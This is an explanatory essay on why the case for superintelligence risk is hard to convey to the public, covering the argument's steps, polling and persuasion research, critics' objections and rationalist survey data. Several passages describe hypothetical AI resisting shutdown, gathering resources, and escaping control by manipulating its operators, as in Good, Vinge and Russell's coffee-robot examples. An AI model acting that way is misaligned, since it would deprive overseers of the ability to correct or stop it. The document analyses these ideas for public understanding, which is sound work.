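# Explaining Superintelligence to the Public: Obstacles, Track Record and Strategies

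## What has to be explained, and to whom

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No AI system met that description in late 2026. Since the 1960s, a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people could build superintelligence, that AI itself would speed up the work, and that humans might then lose control of their future. Writers on the subject class both human extinction and a permanent loss of control as existential risks. For decades the argument circulated mostly in technical papers and on internet forums. Its advocates have since tried to explain it to AI researchers, lawmakers and the public, with uneven results.

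A listener may reject the argument because they didn't understand it, or may understand every step and still think it is wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires a plain statement of what the listener was supposed to understand.

### The argument

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence.
2. AI can speed up the making of better AI.
3. A highly capable system need not want what people want.
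4. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. So humans could lose control.

A system "wants" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it picks actions that bring the outcome about. No step in the chain requires machines to have feelings.

The idea that machines might overtake people dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler warned that they would one day hold "real supremacy over the world", according to a timeline by the forum writer lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently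 as the original. Critics such as John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A listener who objects that computers can never really think has therefore not answered this argument.

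I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, contributed the idea that AI can speed up the making of better AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make progress far faster, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

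Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each improvement yields. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), who wrote much of the early argument on the forum LessWrong, explained this using the first nuclear reactor. He began with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases through fission. Suppose each improvement to an AI makes possible k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2, and progress stalls. If k is slightly above 1, growth sustains itself but is slow, much like that of the world economy, and people have some time to react. If k is far above 1 and each round is short, the AI surpasses its makers before they can respond. Yudkowsky offered the reactor only as an illustration and treated the true value of k as an open problem.

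Some people who understand this step well reject it, including the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris's *Summary* condenses. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry kept doubling the power of its chips only by using far more money and labour, and by one estimate its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. He adds that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather prediction improved only linearly as hardware grew exponentially. These figures describe progress that human researchers made, so they cannot establish what happens when AI does the research. They are still strong evidence against any claim that the explosion must take months,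 but they matter less to the rest of the argument, because a machine that overtakes people over several decades could still have the wrong goals. Chalmers's own version of the argument allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step beyond it.

The standard version of the claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a system could be brilliant and care only about calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky supported the thesis by describing how such a system could be built. If a program can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting it to something that carries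 out those actions creates a powerful agent that pursues paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom did not claim that most AI systems will have alien goals. Yudkowsky went further with a separate thesis, that human values are too complicated for any short instruction such as "make humans happy" to capture. This second thesis makes alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, look difficult as well as necessary.

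The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the link from goals to power. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. A system is more likely to reach a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. Money, energy and computing power also help with nearly every goal. Even an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a human urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people have good reasons to. He also attached conditions that popular versions usually omit.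 Gathering resources has to be worth the effort, and he admitted that nobody fully understands the calculation facing a system surrounded by equally powerful rivals.

People lose control of a system if it has the wrong goals and is better than its makers at getting its way. Locking it up or switching it off might not prevent this. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reprints, Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, "helpful advice" to the jailers would bring about an escape. Neither scenario requires an AI that hates anyone. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and said the danger came from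 scarce resources that both people and machines could use. Many listeners also think the conclusion is stronger than it is. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that even a very fast intelligence explosion would not be inevitably good or bad, and that the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

The balance of Good's argument shifts easily when others retell it. Good opened his paper by stating that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the paper's most famous sentence, he called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this condition, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky both ended the quotation just before it, leaving out the only part of the sentence that concerns control.

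### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Many people first met these ideas under the name "Singularity". According to Chalmers, Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, and his 1993 paper and a popular 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it into wider use. By then it covered several different claims. In a 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

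The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

Vinge's idea of the event horizon is that once minds smarter than human ones exist, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. The strong form adds that the future becomes completely unpredictable, because foreseeing what a superhuman mind will do would require being at least as intelligent.

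The intelligence explosion is Good's loop, in which AI improves AI. The strong claim is that k exceeds 1 and the loop reaches superintelligence quickly, before it hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends a curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon claim, and that smarter designers will not bend the curve, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. He complained of writers who mashed the three into "Singularity paste". But Vinge had already mixed them in his 1993 paper, where he based his forecast on the steady trend in computer hardware, described a point at which "our models must be discarded", and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

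The word "singularity" also has a stricter mathematical use. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years of their designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The intervals keep halving and add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers noted that physics forbids this, and used the word for Good's intelligence explosion instead.

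The idea of accelerating change is little help in explaining the risk because it includes no claim about goals or control. A reader who accepts all of Kurzweil's curves can still expect a splendid future, and one who finds his dates absurd may assume that the case for danger fails too. Yudkowsky also described a fourth, mocking meaning, in which some nerds await a vague apocalypse as a kind of religion. He thought people picked this up from blog posts about newspaper articles. People who know only this version have heard of the subject but none of the argument.

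### Audiences and outcomes

Evidence about how people receive the argument comes from four audiences. Forum readers, on LessWrong and on older mailing lists such as the extropians list of 1991, sought the subject out and had the patience for long texts. AI researchers know the technology first-hand, but Chalmers found in 2010 that most of them, like most philosophers, had shown little interest in the topic, and he suspected that its speculative flavour put them off. Policymakers have little time and need something they can fund, regulate or forbid. The general public meets the subject mainly through the news, and most of its members face the greatest inferential distance, which is the number of unfamiliar steps between what they already accept and the claim.

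A CBS News story from September 2026, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, gives an idea of what reaches this last group. It explains what superintelligence is and reports that AI might come to improve itself, that several experts fear a loss of control, and that companies cannot reliably align their current systems. It does not explain why an AI would gather resources or resist shutdown, which is the step that connects a badly chosen goal to a danger for everyone. Without that step, the conclusion rests on the authority of the people quoted.

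Such a message can have four quite different effects.

- Awareness is knowing that the claim exists and roughly what it is. A reader who finishes the CBS story and can say what "superintelligence" means has gained awareness.
- Belief is thinking the claim true or probable. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would more likely than not end in a loss of control within a few decades; a reader who comes to agree has changed a belief.
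- Salience is how important people find the issue compared with others. It rises when a voter who used to name prices or health care as the country's most pressing problem names AI.
- Action is doing something about it, such as signing the petition of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

Each effect can occur without the next. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, knows the argument well but told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near matching general human abilities, so more awareness would not change her beliefs. Someone else may think catastrophe is likely but distant, or impossible to prevent, and still vote on other issues, such as taxes. People who believe the argument and are very concerned can also act in opposite ways. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation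 from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, while Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher there, publicly put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Losses also multiply across the four stages, so a message that succeeded with half of the remaining audience at each one would move one person in sixteen to act.

People's actions also don't prove what they believe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that month that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. A count of the bill's supporters would not show how many backed it because they feared extinction, disliked the power of a few companies, or worried about jobs.

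### Polls, pre-post studies and experiments

Researchers measure such effects in three main ways, each suited to different questions. In a poll, they ask a sample of people what they think at one moment. If the sample resembles the population, the answers can be used to estimate what the population thinks, give or take about three percentage points for a random sample of 1,000. A poll can show that half of adults worry about AI in a given month, but not what made them worry. Even polls taken before and after a book appears cannot separate the book's effect from that of everything else in the news.

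A pre-post study questions the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group. Suppose 40% of participants think AI could cause human extinction before they read an essay, and 52% think so afterwards. The essay may have caused the whole 12-point increase, but the first round of questions may also have prompted people to think about the issue, some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, or an alarming news story may have appeared between the two rounds.

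A randomised experiment deals with these rival explanations by assigning people by chance to read the essay, something else, or nothing. All the groups then live through the same news and answer the same questions. If belief in the comparison group rises from 40% to 47%, the essay accounts for only five of the twelve points. Detecting an effect this small requires many participants, because even with 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points in the final answers.

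An experiment that randomly assigns paid volunteers to read an essay can show that it changed their minds, but not that it would change the minds of the country's population, because the volunteers weren't randomly selected from that population. The volunteers also read the essay because someone asked them to, whereas outside the study people choose what to read, and those who choose an essay on superintelligence are often already interested in the subject. This self-selection most distorts surveys of a book's readers or a forum's members, since people whom the text bored or repelled have usually stopped reading or left before the survey.

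## Why the argument is hard to convey

People who accept the argument have offered many explanations for why it often fails to persuade. Some blame its length, others listeners' psychology, and others the films, sales talk and shifting vocabulary that surround the subject. Psychologists have tested several of these mechanisms, but mostly on other topics, such as oil-soaked birds and pollution figures, so their results may not carry over to AI.

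### Obstacles in the argument

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) traces the difficulty to human evolution. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is. Almost any claim was one step of reasoning from what everyone knew, and a person who made a claim without obvious support was probably a liar or a fool. Yudkowsky thought that people still judge speakers this way. When a specialist explains only one step of the reasoning and the audience needs several, the audience decides that the specialist is crazy.

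His example was a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. A physicist, who has learned how much simplicity mattered from Newton to Einstein, finds this powerful, but other people find it only mildly interesting. A similar gap in background knowledge affects the claim that a machine could end up with the wrong goals. AI researchers know that developers train modern systems rather than writing out their rules, so a system can behave in ways nobody chose. A listener who pictures a programmer typing instructions will ask why nobody simply tells the machine not to hurt people. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of newspaper articles, social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, found that the way developers create AI was one of three main subjects of debate. It also listed communication with colleagues, friends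 and family among four main difficulties people face in making sense of AI.

Yudkowsky gave no experimental evidence for his account, and the evolutionary part would be hard to test. The advice to start from what the audience already accepts is sound regardless. But a speaker can use the idea of inferential distance to explain away any rejection, by deciding that the listener missed a step without considering whether the step was weak.

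There is better evidence that speakers fail to notice when they have lost their listeners. *Illusion of Transparency* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an experiment by psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly. Speakers read aloud ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and tried to convey one of the meanings. They thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. People who overheard them and knew the intended meaning guessed 56%, so a colleague may judge an explanation better than the person giving it. Speakers who believed they had succeeded were wrong about a quarter of the time. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported this figure as "nearly half", apparently confusing it with how often speakers who had failed believed they had succeeded.

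*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), a larger, preregistered experiment, found a wider gap. In it, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One partner spoke 12 ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four possible meanings of each by voice alone. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%. The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. They were right 35% of the time but thought the figure was 65%.

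The researchers thought their result applied directly to one-way communication such as letters and lectures, and less certainly to conversation, where people can ask questions. Most explanations of superintelligence are one-way. But the experiment measured whether people could detect a tone of voice, which is a different task from following a chain of reasoning. Studies of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge are slightly more relevant. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* describes a 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, in which people tapped the rhythms of famous songs on a table. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to name half the songs. Listeners named three out of 120. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments in which people who had studied trivia questions estimated how many novices would know the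 answers, and their own knowledge distorted the estimates. An expert on AI may likewise mentally supply steps that the listener never hears. The listeners' overconfidence also matters, because a reader who reports having understood an essay may be mistaken.

Advocates also have to choose between scenarios that are easy to picture and scenarios that are likely. Suppose a story of AI takeover has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener can therefore consistently find every step likely and the whole story unlikely. Specifying the month of the takeover or the weapon the AI uses lowers the chance further.

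Such details nevertheless make a story more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of an event in the following year. One group considered a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion is only one way a break could happen.

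This bias should at first help someone who tells a detailed story about AI, but if a critic shows that one detail is implausible, the audience may think the whole argument has failed. A speaker who leaves out the details avoids this problem but has to ask people to fear something they cannot picture. The chance of disaster may also be higher than 33%, since other routes might lead there. With two independent routes of 33% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 55%. But independence is a strong assumption. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list by a research group that studies the future of AI, includes a warning that the arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms.

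Anyone who shortens the argument has to decide what to leave out. In *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024), the LessWrong user jemist criticised three short explanations for the public. One, from the AI Impacts list, was that developers create AI by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". jemist expected most readers to know every word and still not understand the sentence, because it squeezes the whole idea of machine learning into one phrase. In jemist's own version, the computer learns to produce certain outputs without humans telling it how. A commenter pointed out that "output" is also a programmer's word.

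A friend of jemist made a poster for the campaign group Pause AI that contrasted a narrow AI, which learns chess by playing chess, with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. jemist's partner took this to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The poster included a colourful example but left out the definition readers needed, which is that an AGI can do many different kinds of task.

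Another passage from the list compared people's future with the present position of orangutans. In the original caption, an orangutan uses a stick "to control juice", while humans use tools and organisation to control the orangutan. The question that follows is whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. jemist thought this sounded as if aliens had written it, and suggested a plainer version: chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but humans can put them in zoos, so are chimpanzees better off because a more intelligent species exists? This version is easier to read but omits the idea that the weaker party is building the stronger one. One commenter preferred the original question largely for that reason. Another rejected the comparison altogether because apes did not invent humans and evolution works nothing like the way companies train AI, an objection that clearer wording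 cannot answer and may invite.

jemist had not tested any of the rewrites, and relied on instinct and on conversations with people outside the field. A drama teacher among the commenters guessed that only about ten of the hundred or so people they regularly met would understand the examples in 20 seconds.

### Obstacles in the listener

People tend to extend growth in a straight line. Suppose that AI ability, on some measure, doubles every six months. In five years it doubles ten times and so grows 1,024-fold. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes the same amount is added every six months will expect 11-fold growth.

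In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly rising series of numbers, such as yearly pollution figures. Often two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and teaching them about exponential growth beforehand did not help. Joris Lammers and colleagues had more success in March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. Americans they warned about this error gave higher estimates of how fast the virus would spread and were more willing to support social distancing.

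The pandemic result suggests that correcting this error can change which policies people support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blamed the same bias for making *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, feel unrealistic to the public. During the pandemic, however, epidemiologists could count infections every day and knew why they were multiplying, whereas people still dispute whether AI will keep improving exponentially. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that good ideas get harder to find may expect progress to slow without making any mistake in arithmetic. The bias also affects only beliefs about speed, so it cannot explain why someone doubts that an AI would have harmful goals.

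People's concern often doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a survey from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Different groups read that the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and they offered on average about $80, $78 and $88. A common explanation is that people imagine a single suffering bird and decide how much they care about that image. If so, a warning that superintelligence threatens everyone on Earth may cause little more concern than a warning that it threatens many people.

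In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the British and American public, as well as British students, to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants were asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a version of this question, thought the step to extinction mattered far more because it also prevents every future generation from existing. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him.

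These answers make sense if only the people now alive count, because killing the first 80% is then four times as bad as killing the remaining 20%. So they do not show that people ignore numbers. The participants seem to have focused on immediate deaths and given less thought to the lost future. When told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future, about three-quarters judged extinction uniquely bad. Participants also agreed that humanity should prevent extinction. The study therefore helps explain why calling a risk "existential" rather than "catastrophic" may add little urgency, but it gives no reason to think that people would dismiss a danger to everyone alive.

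Some writers believe that people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked existential risk last, relied on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred an essay praising the United States to one criticising it. In 2022, a group of 17 laboratories reported that they had repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants, partly with advice from the original researchers, and had not found the effect.

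Even if the effect were solid, defending one's country is not the same as ignoring a warning. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 127 articles on frightening messages, many of them about health. Such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they told people what they could do. Trippenbach and colleagues also credited *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion, though it is full of death. They attributed its success to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. That explanation suggests that lack of personal experience is an obstacle, and weakens the case that mentioning death is itself the problem. A warning of certain death may still put people off if it gives them nothing to do.

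One claim is that people engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their lives, and nobody has watched a superintelligent machine take control. The claim draws on a laboratory finding called the self-reference effect. In 1977, the psychologist Timothy Rogers and colleagues found that people remembered words better after deciding whether the words described them than after judging the words' sound or meaning. The study tested memory for adjectives, so it explains little about what makes voters worry.

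Trippenbach and colleagues had more relevant evidence in online search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of statements about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Parents could imagine this happening to their own child. But the data can't show how much of the rise was due to the story's closeness to everyday life, its novelty, or the amount of press coverage. Since then, people have gained more real events to compare the argument with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) refers to numerous security incidents in which AI systems went rogue, though none involved a machine more capable than all humans.

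### Obstacles in the surroundings

For many people, the nearest comparison to superintelligence is a film. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help audiences imagine a loss of control but distort their idea of the real dangers. A film needs a villain the audience can hate and a hero with some chance of winning. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine could be dangerous without malice, and that a sufficiently capable one would leave its opponents little chance. People who learned about the danger from films may therefore reject a version of the argument that no serious advocate holds.

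The best experimental evidence concerns how fiction affects what people think they know. In 2003 Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues gave people short stories that contained false statements about the world. On later general-knowledge tests, readers gave some of these falsehoods as answers, and Marsh and Lisa Fazio found in 2006 that warning readers beforehand did not prevent this. The falsehoods were single, quiz-style facts, so applying the results to a person's whole picture of AI is a large extrapolation. The experiments also tested whether people believe false statements in fiction, not whether they dismiss a claim because it sounds like a film. Vinge's second career as a science-fiction writer probably did not help him persuade listeners who react that way.

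The argument reminds other listeners of religion. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar Robert Geraci compared popular writing on robotics and AI with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic literature. In both, he found the expectation that a flawed present would give way to a perfect world, where people would have new and better bodies. His main examples, such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, promised that people would live on as software. The comparison fits these hopes of salvation better than it fits Good's loop or Bostrom's account of goals, neither of which involves eternal life. But it also fits the broad outline of a warning that a superhuman power will soon arrive and decide humanity's fate.

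Someone who rejects the warning because it resembles religious prophecy is using a sensible shortcut, since every past prophecy of the end of the world has failed. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a prophecy that came true. The resemblance also doesn't show that any step of the argument is wrong. A fairer test is whether believers make claims that could turn out wrong and accept the result. Vinge made such a claim when he gave 2005 to 2030 as the likely period for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. If the period passes without it and believers just name a later date, the comparison with prophecy will look stronger. Geraci's evidence comes from texts, so it cannot show how many listeners reject the argument because of the resemblance.

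Research on persuasion bears more directly on suspicion of the companies. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people statements from a convicted criminal and from a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. Each was more persuasive when he argued against his own interests, and even the criminal could persuade people when he argued for more powerful courts.

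To judge an AI company's warning, a listener has to know the company's interests. A company that warns about its own product seems to risk losing customers. But it may also be advertising how powerful the product is, or asking for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competition from freely available models. Executives at companies developing advanced AI still issue such warnings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

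Ng's accusation may be right about some companies, but it cannot explain the argument's origin, since Turing and Good had no AI products to sell. Anthropic has also given the warning to investors. According to Tom's Hardware, it listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale. A prospectus warning differs from one in an interview because investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading. That gives a company a reason to disclose both dangers it takes seriously and remote ones, so the entry does not prove that Anthropic thinks disaster is likely.

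The meaning of "superintelligence", the argument's central word, became less stable in autumn 2026. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order signed on 29 September, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), defines the new term exactly as American law already defined artificial intelligence, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Federal documents therefore use "Super Intelligence" even for a program that recommends films. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that would reflect the most advanced systems.

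The Hindustan Times said the new term was meant to improve the public image of a technology that many Americans blamed for high electricity prices and lost jobs. Trump complained that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence fake. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (2026) reports that Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that the new term exaggerates what present systems can do. It also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called such names "just marketing".

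By 6 December agencies had mostly complied, but Giella found both terms on the same government web pages. The State Department described Pax Silica, an agreement about the AI supply chain, as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new one for language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which is another meaning. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and a voter who had learned the word from a federal website could easily think that he wanted to ban chatbots.

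In 1995, Keysar and Bridget Bly ran an experiment that suggests why specialists may underestimate this problem. They taught some people that the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and others that it means the future looks gloomy. Yudkowsky reported that each group expected a stranger who had never heard the idiom to guess the meaning the group had just learned. People who have used "superintelligence" for years to mean something far beyond human ability may likewise expect the public to hear it that way. Unlike most of the psychological obstacles, this one has an easy remedy, which is to state the meaning when the word first comes up.

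### Listeners who understood and disagreed

Many people who reject the argument, or accept only part of it, know it well, yet most of these explanations assume that it is sound and that something keeps people from seeing this. Before Katja Grace wrote the AI Impacts list with Nathan Young, she published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of the gaps she saw in the case for danger. She argued that "goal-directed" is a vague term, and that a system could be very useful without pursuing any goal as single-mindedly as the argument requires. She also thought that an AI's values might differ from human ones by too little to cause a disaster. In her view, these gaps left the danger uncertain and well short of overwhelmingly likely.

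Grace also objects to the comparison with apes, because humans may dominate other animals by sharing knowledge and passing it on rather than through individual intelligence. The AI Impacts list adds that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to dominate them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes the danger seriously, had already partly answered this in 2020. Developers can copy an AI system many times, and the copies can learn from one another, so AI systems might gain the advantages of culture too. If he is right, culture gives humans no lasting advantage over AI. But this does not show that the copies would cooperate against humans.

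Critics also point to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from the public's and are more capable than any one person, yet have not ended human control of the world. Yudkowsky answers that a corporation cannot think much better than its best employees, so it is a poor model of a machine that can. The remaining question is how far and how fast AI could surpass people, which Thorstad's objections address.

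In a 2019 article, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that an AI would have no such urge unless somebody built it in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would build such a machine without safeguards. He thought engineers would notice and correct faults, as they do with other technology.

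LeCun and Russell understood each other. LeCun was counting on repeated chances to fix mistakes, while Russell feared that a capable enough system might prevent people from fixing them. Better explanation cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how soon warning signs appear and whether developers act on them.

Other people accept the danger but dispute how urgent it is or how much public attention it deserves. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to the AI Impacts list, calls the risk "absolutely real" but too distant to justify slowing down. Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, among others, have argued that talk of extinction distracts from more pressing problems. Defenders can answer that a danger may be real even if discussing it has drawbacks, and that governments can deal with more than one problem.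 This is only a partial answer, because lawmakers' time is limited and the critics may be right about how to use it.

Misunderstanding and informed disagreement should look different. People who reject the argument because they missed a step should change their minds after a patient explanation. People who understood it but found a step weak should be able to restate the argument, name the step, and keep their view after further discussion, as many experts did in studies where they debated opponents. jemist advised writers to imagine how a listener would summarise what they had learned, but asking a real listener would be better, given how badly the Mandarin speakers judged their own success. People who agree should be asked too, because someone who accepts the conclusion because a famous scientist does may understand the argument no better than someone who rejects it because of *The Terminator*.

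## How long technical writing fared among its own readers

One way to deal with inferential distance is to write out every step. Yudkowsky tried this in the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that he wrote mainly between 2006 and 2009. He published the first essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later ones on LessWrong. The readers who gathered around these sites became known as the rationalist community. They have surveyed themselves every few years since 2009, and the surveys record how many of them have read the essays.

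### Who read the Sequences

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran most of the early surveys, including the one he described in *2011 Survey Results* (2011). A LessWrong user called Screwtape revived them with *2022 Survey Results* (2023). Two early surveys and two later ones give comparable figures for how much of the Sequences respondents had read.

| Survey | Respondents | All or nearly all | Half to three-quarters | A quarter or less | None | Arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel |
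|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 23% | 31% | 37% | 8% | 18% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 26% | 31% | 31% | 10% | 22% |
| 2022 | 186 | 40% | 29% | 21% | 10% | 29% |
| 2023 | 558 | 38% | 21% | 31% | 9% | 28% |

"A quarter or less" includes people who only glanced at the essays or read a selection of highlights. Two of the published percentages were misprints, so the reading figures here come from the original counts.

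The share of respondents who had read nearly everything rose from about a quarter to almost 40%, but their number did not rise. There were 253 in 2011, 306 in 2012, 73 in 2022 and 211 in 2023. Screwtape suspected that casual readers had stopped finding the survey. It had attracted 3,083 people in 2016 but only 61 in 2020, and those who still took part were probably the most devoted. The answers also depend on where the organisers advertise. In 2023, announcements on two podcasts brought in about as many people as a banner on LessWrong's front page.

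The 2024 survey had 279 respondents. Screwtape opened another in December 2025, but as of June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of the site's surveys and their results, had no report on it.

These readers were well placed to follow a technical argument. About a third were computer scientists in 2011, and more than half worked or studied in computing in 2023. They already knew much of what a general reader would need to learn first, and they liked the site enough to answer a long questionnaire about it. But in all four years, most of them had not finished the Sequences. In 2012, 99 people learned from the questionnaire that the Sequences existed, and Alexander urged them to read the essays so they would understand what everyone else was talking about.

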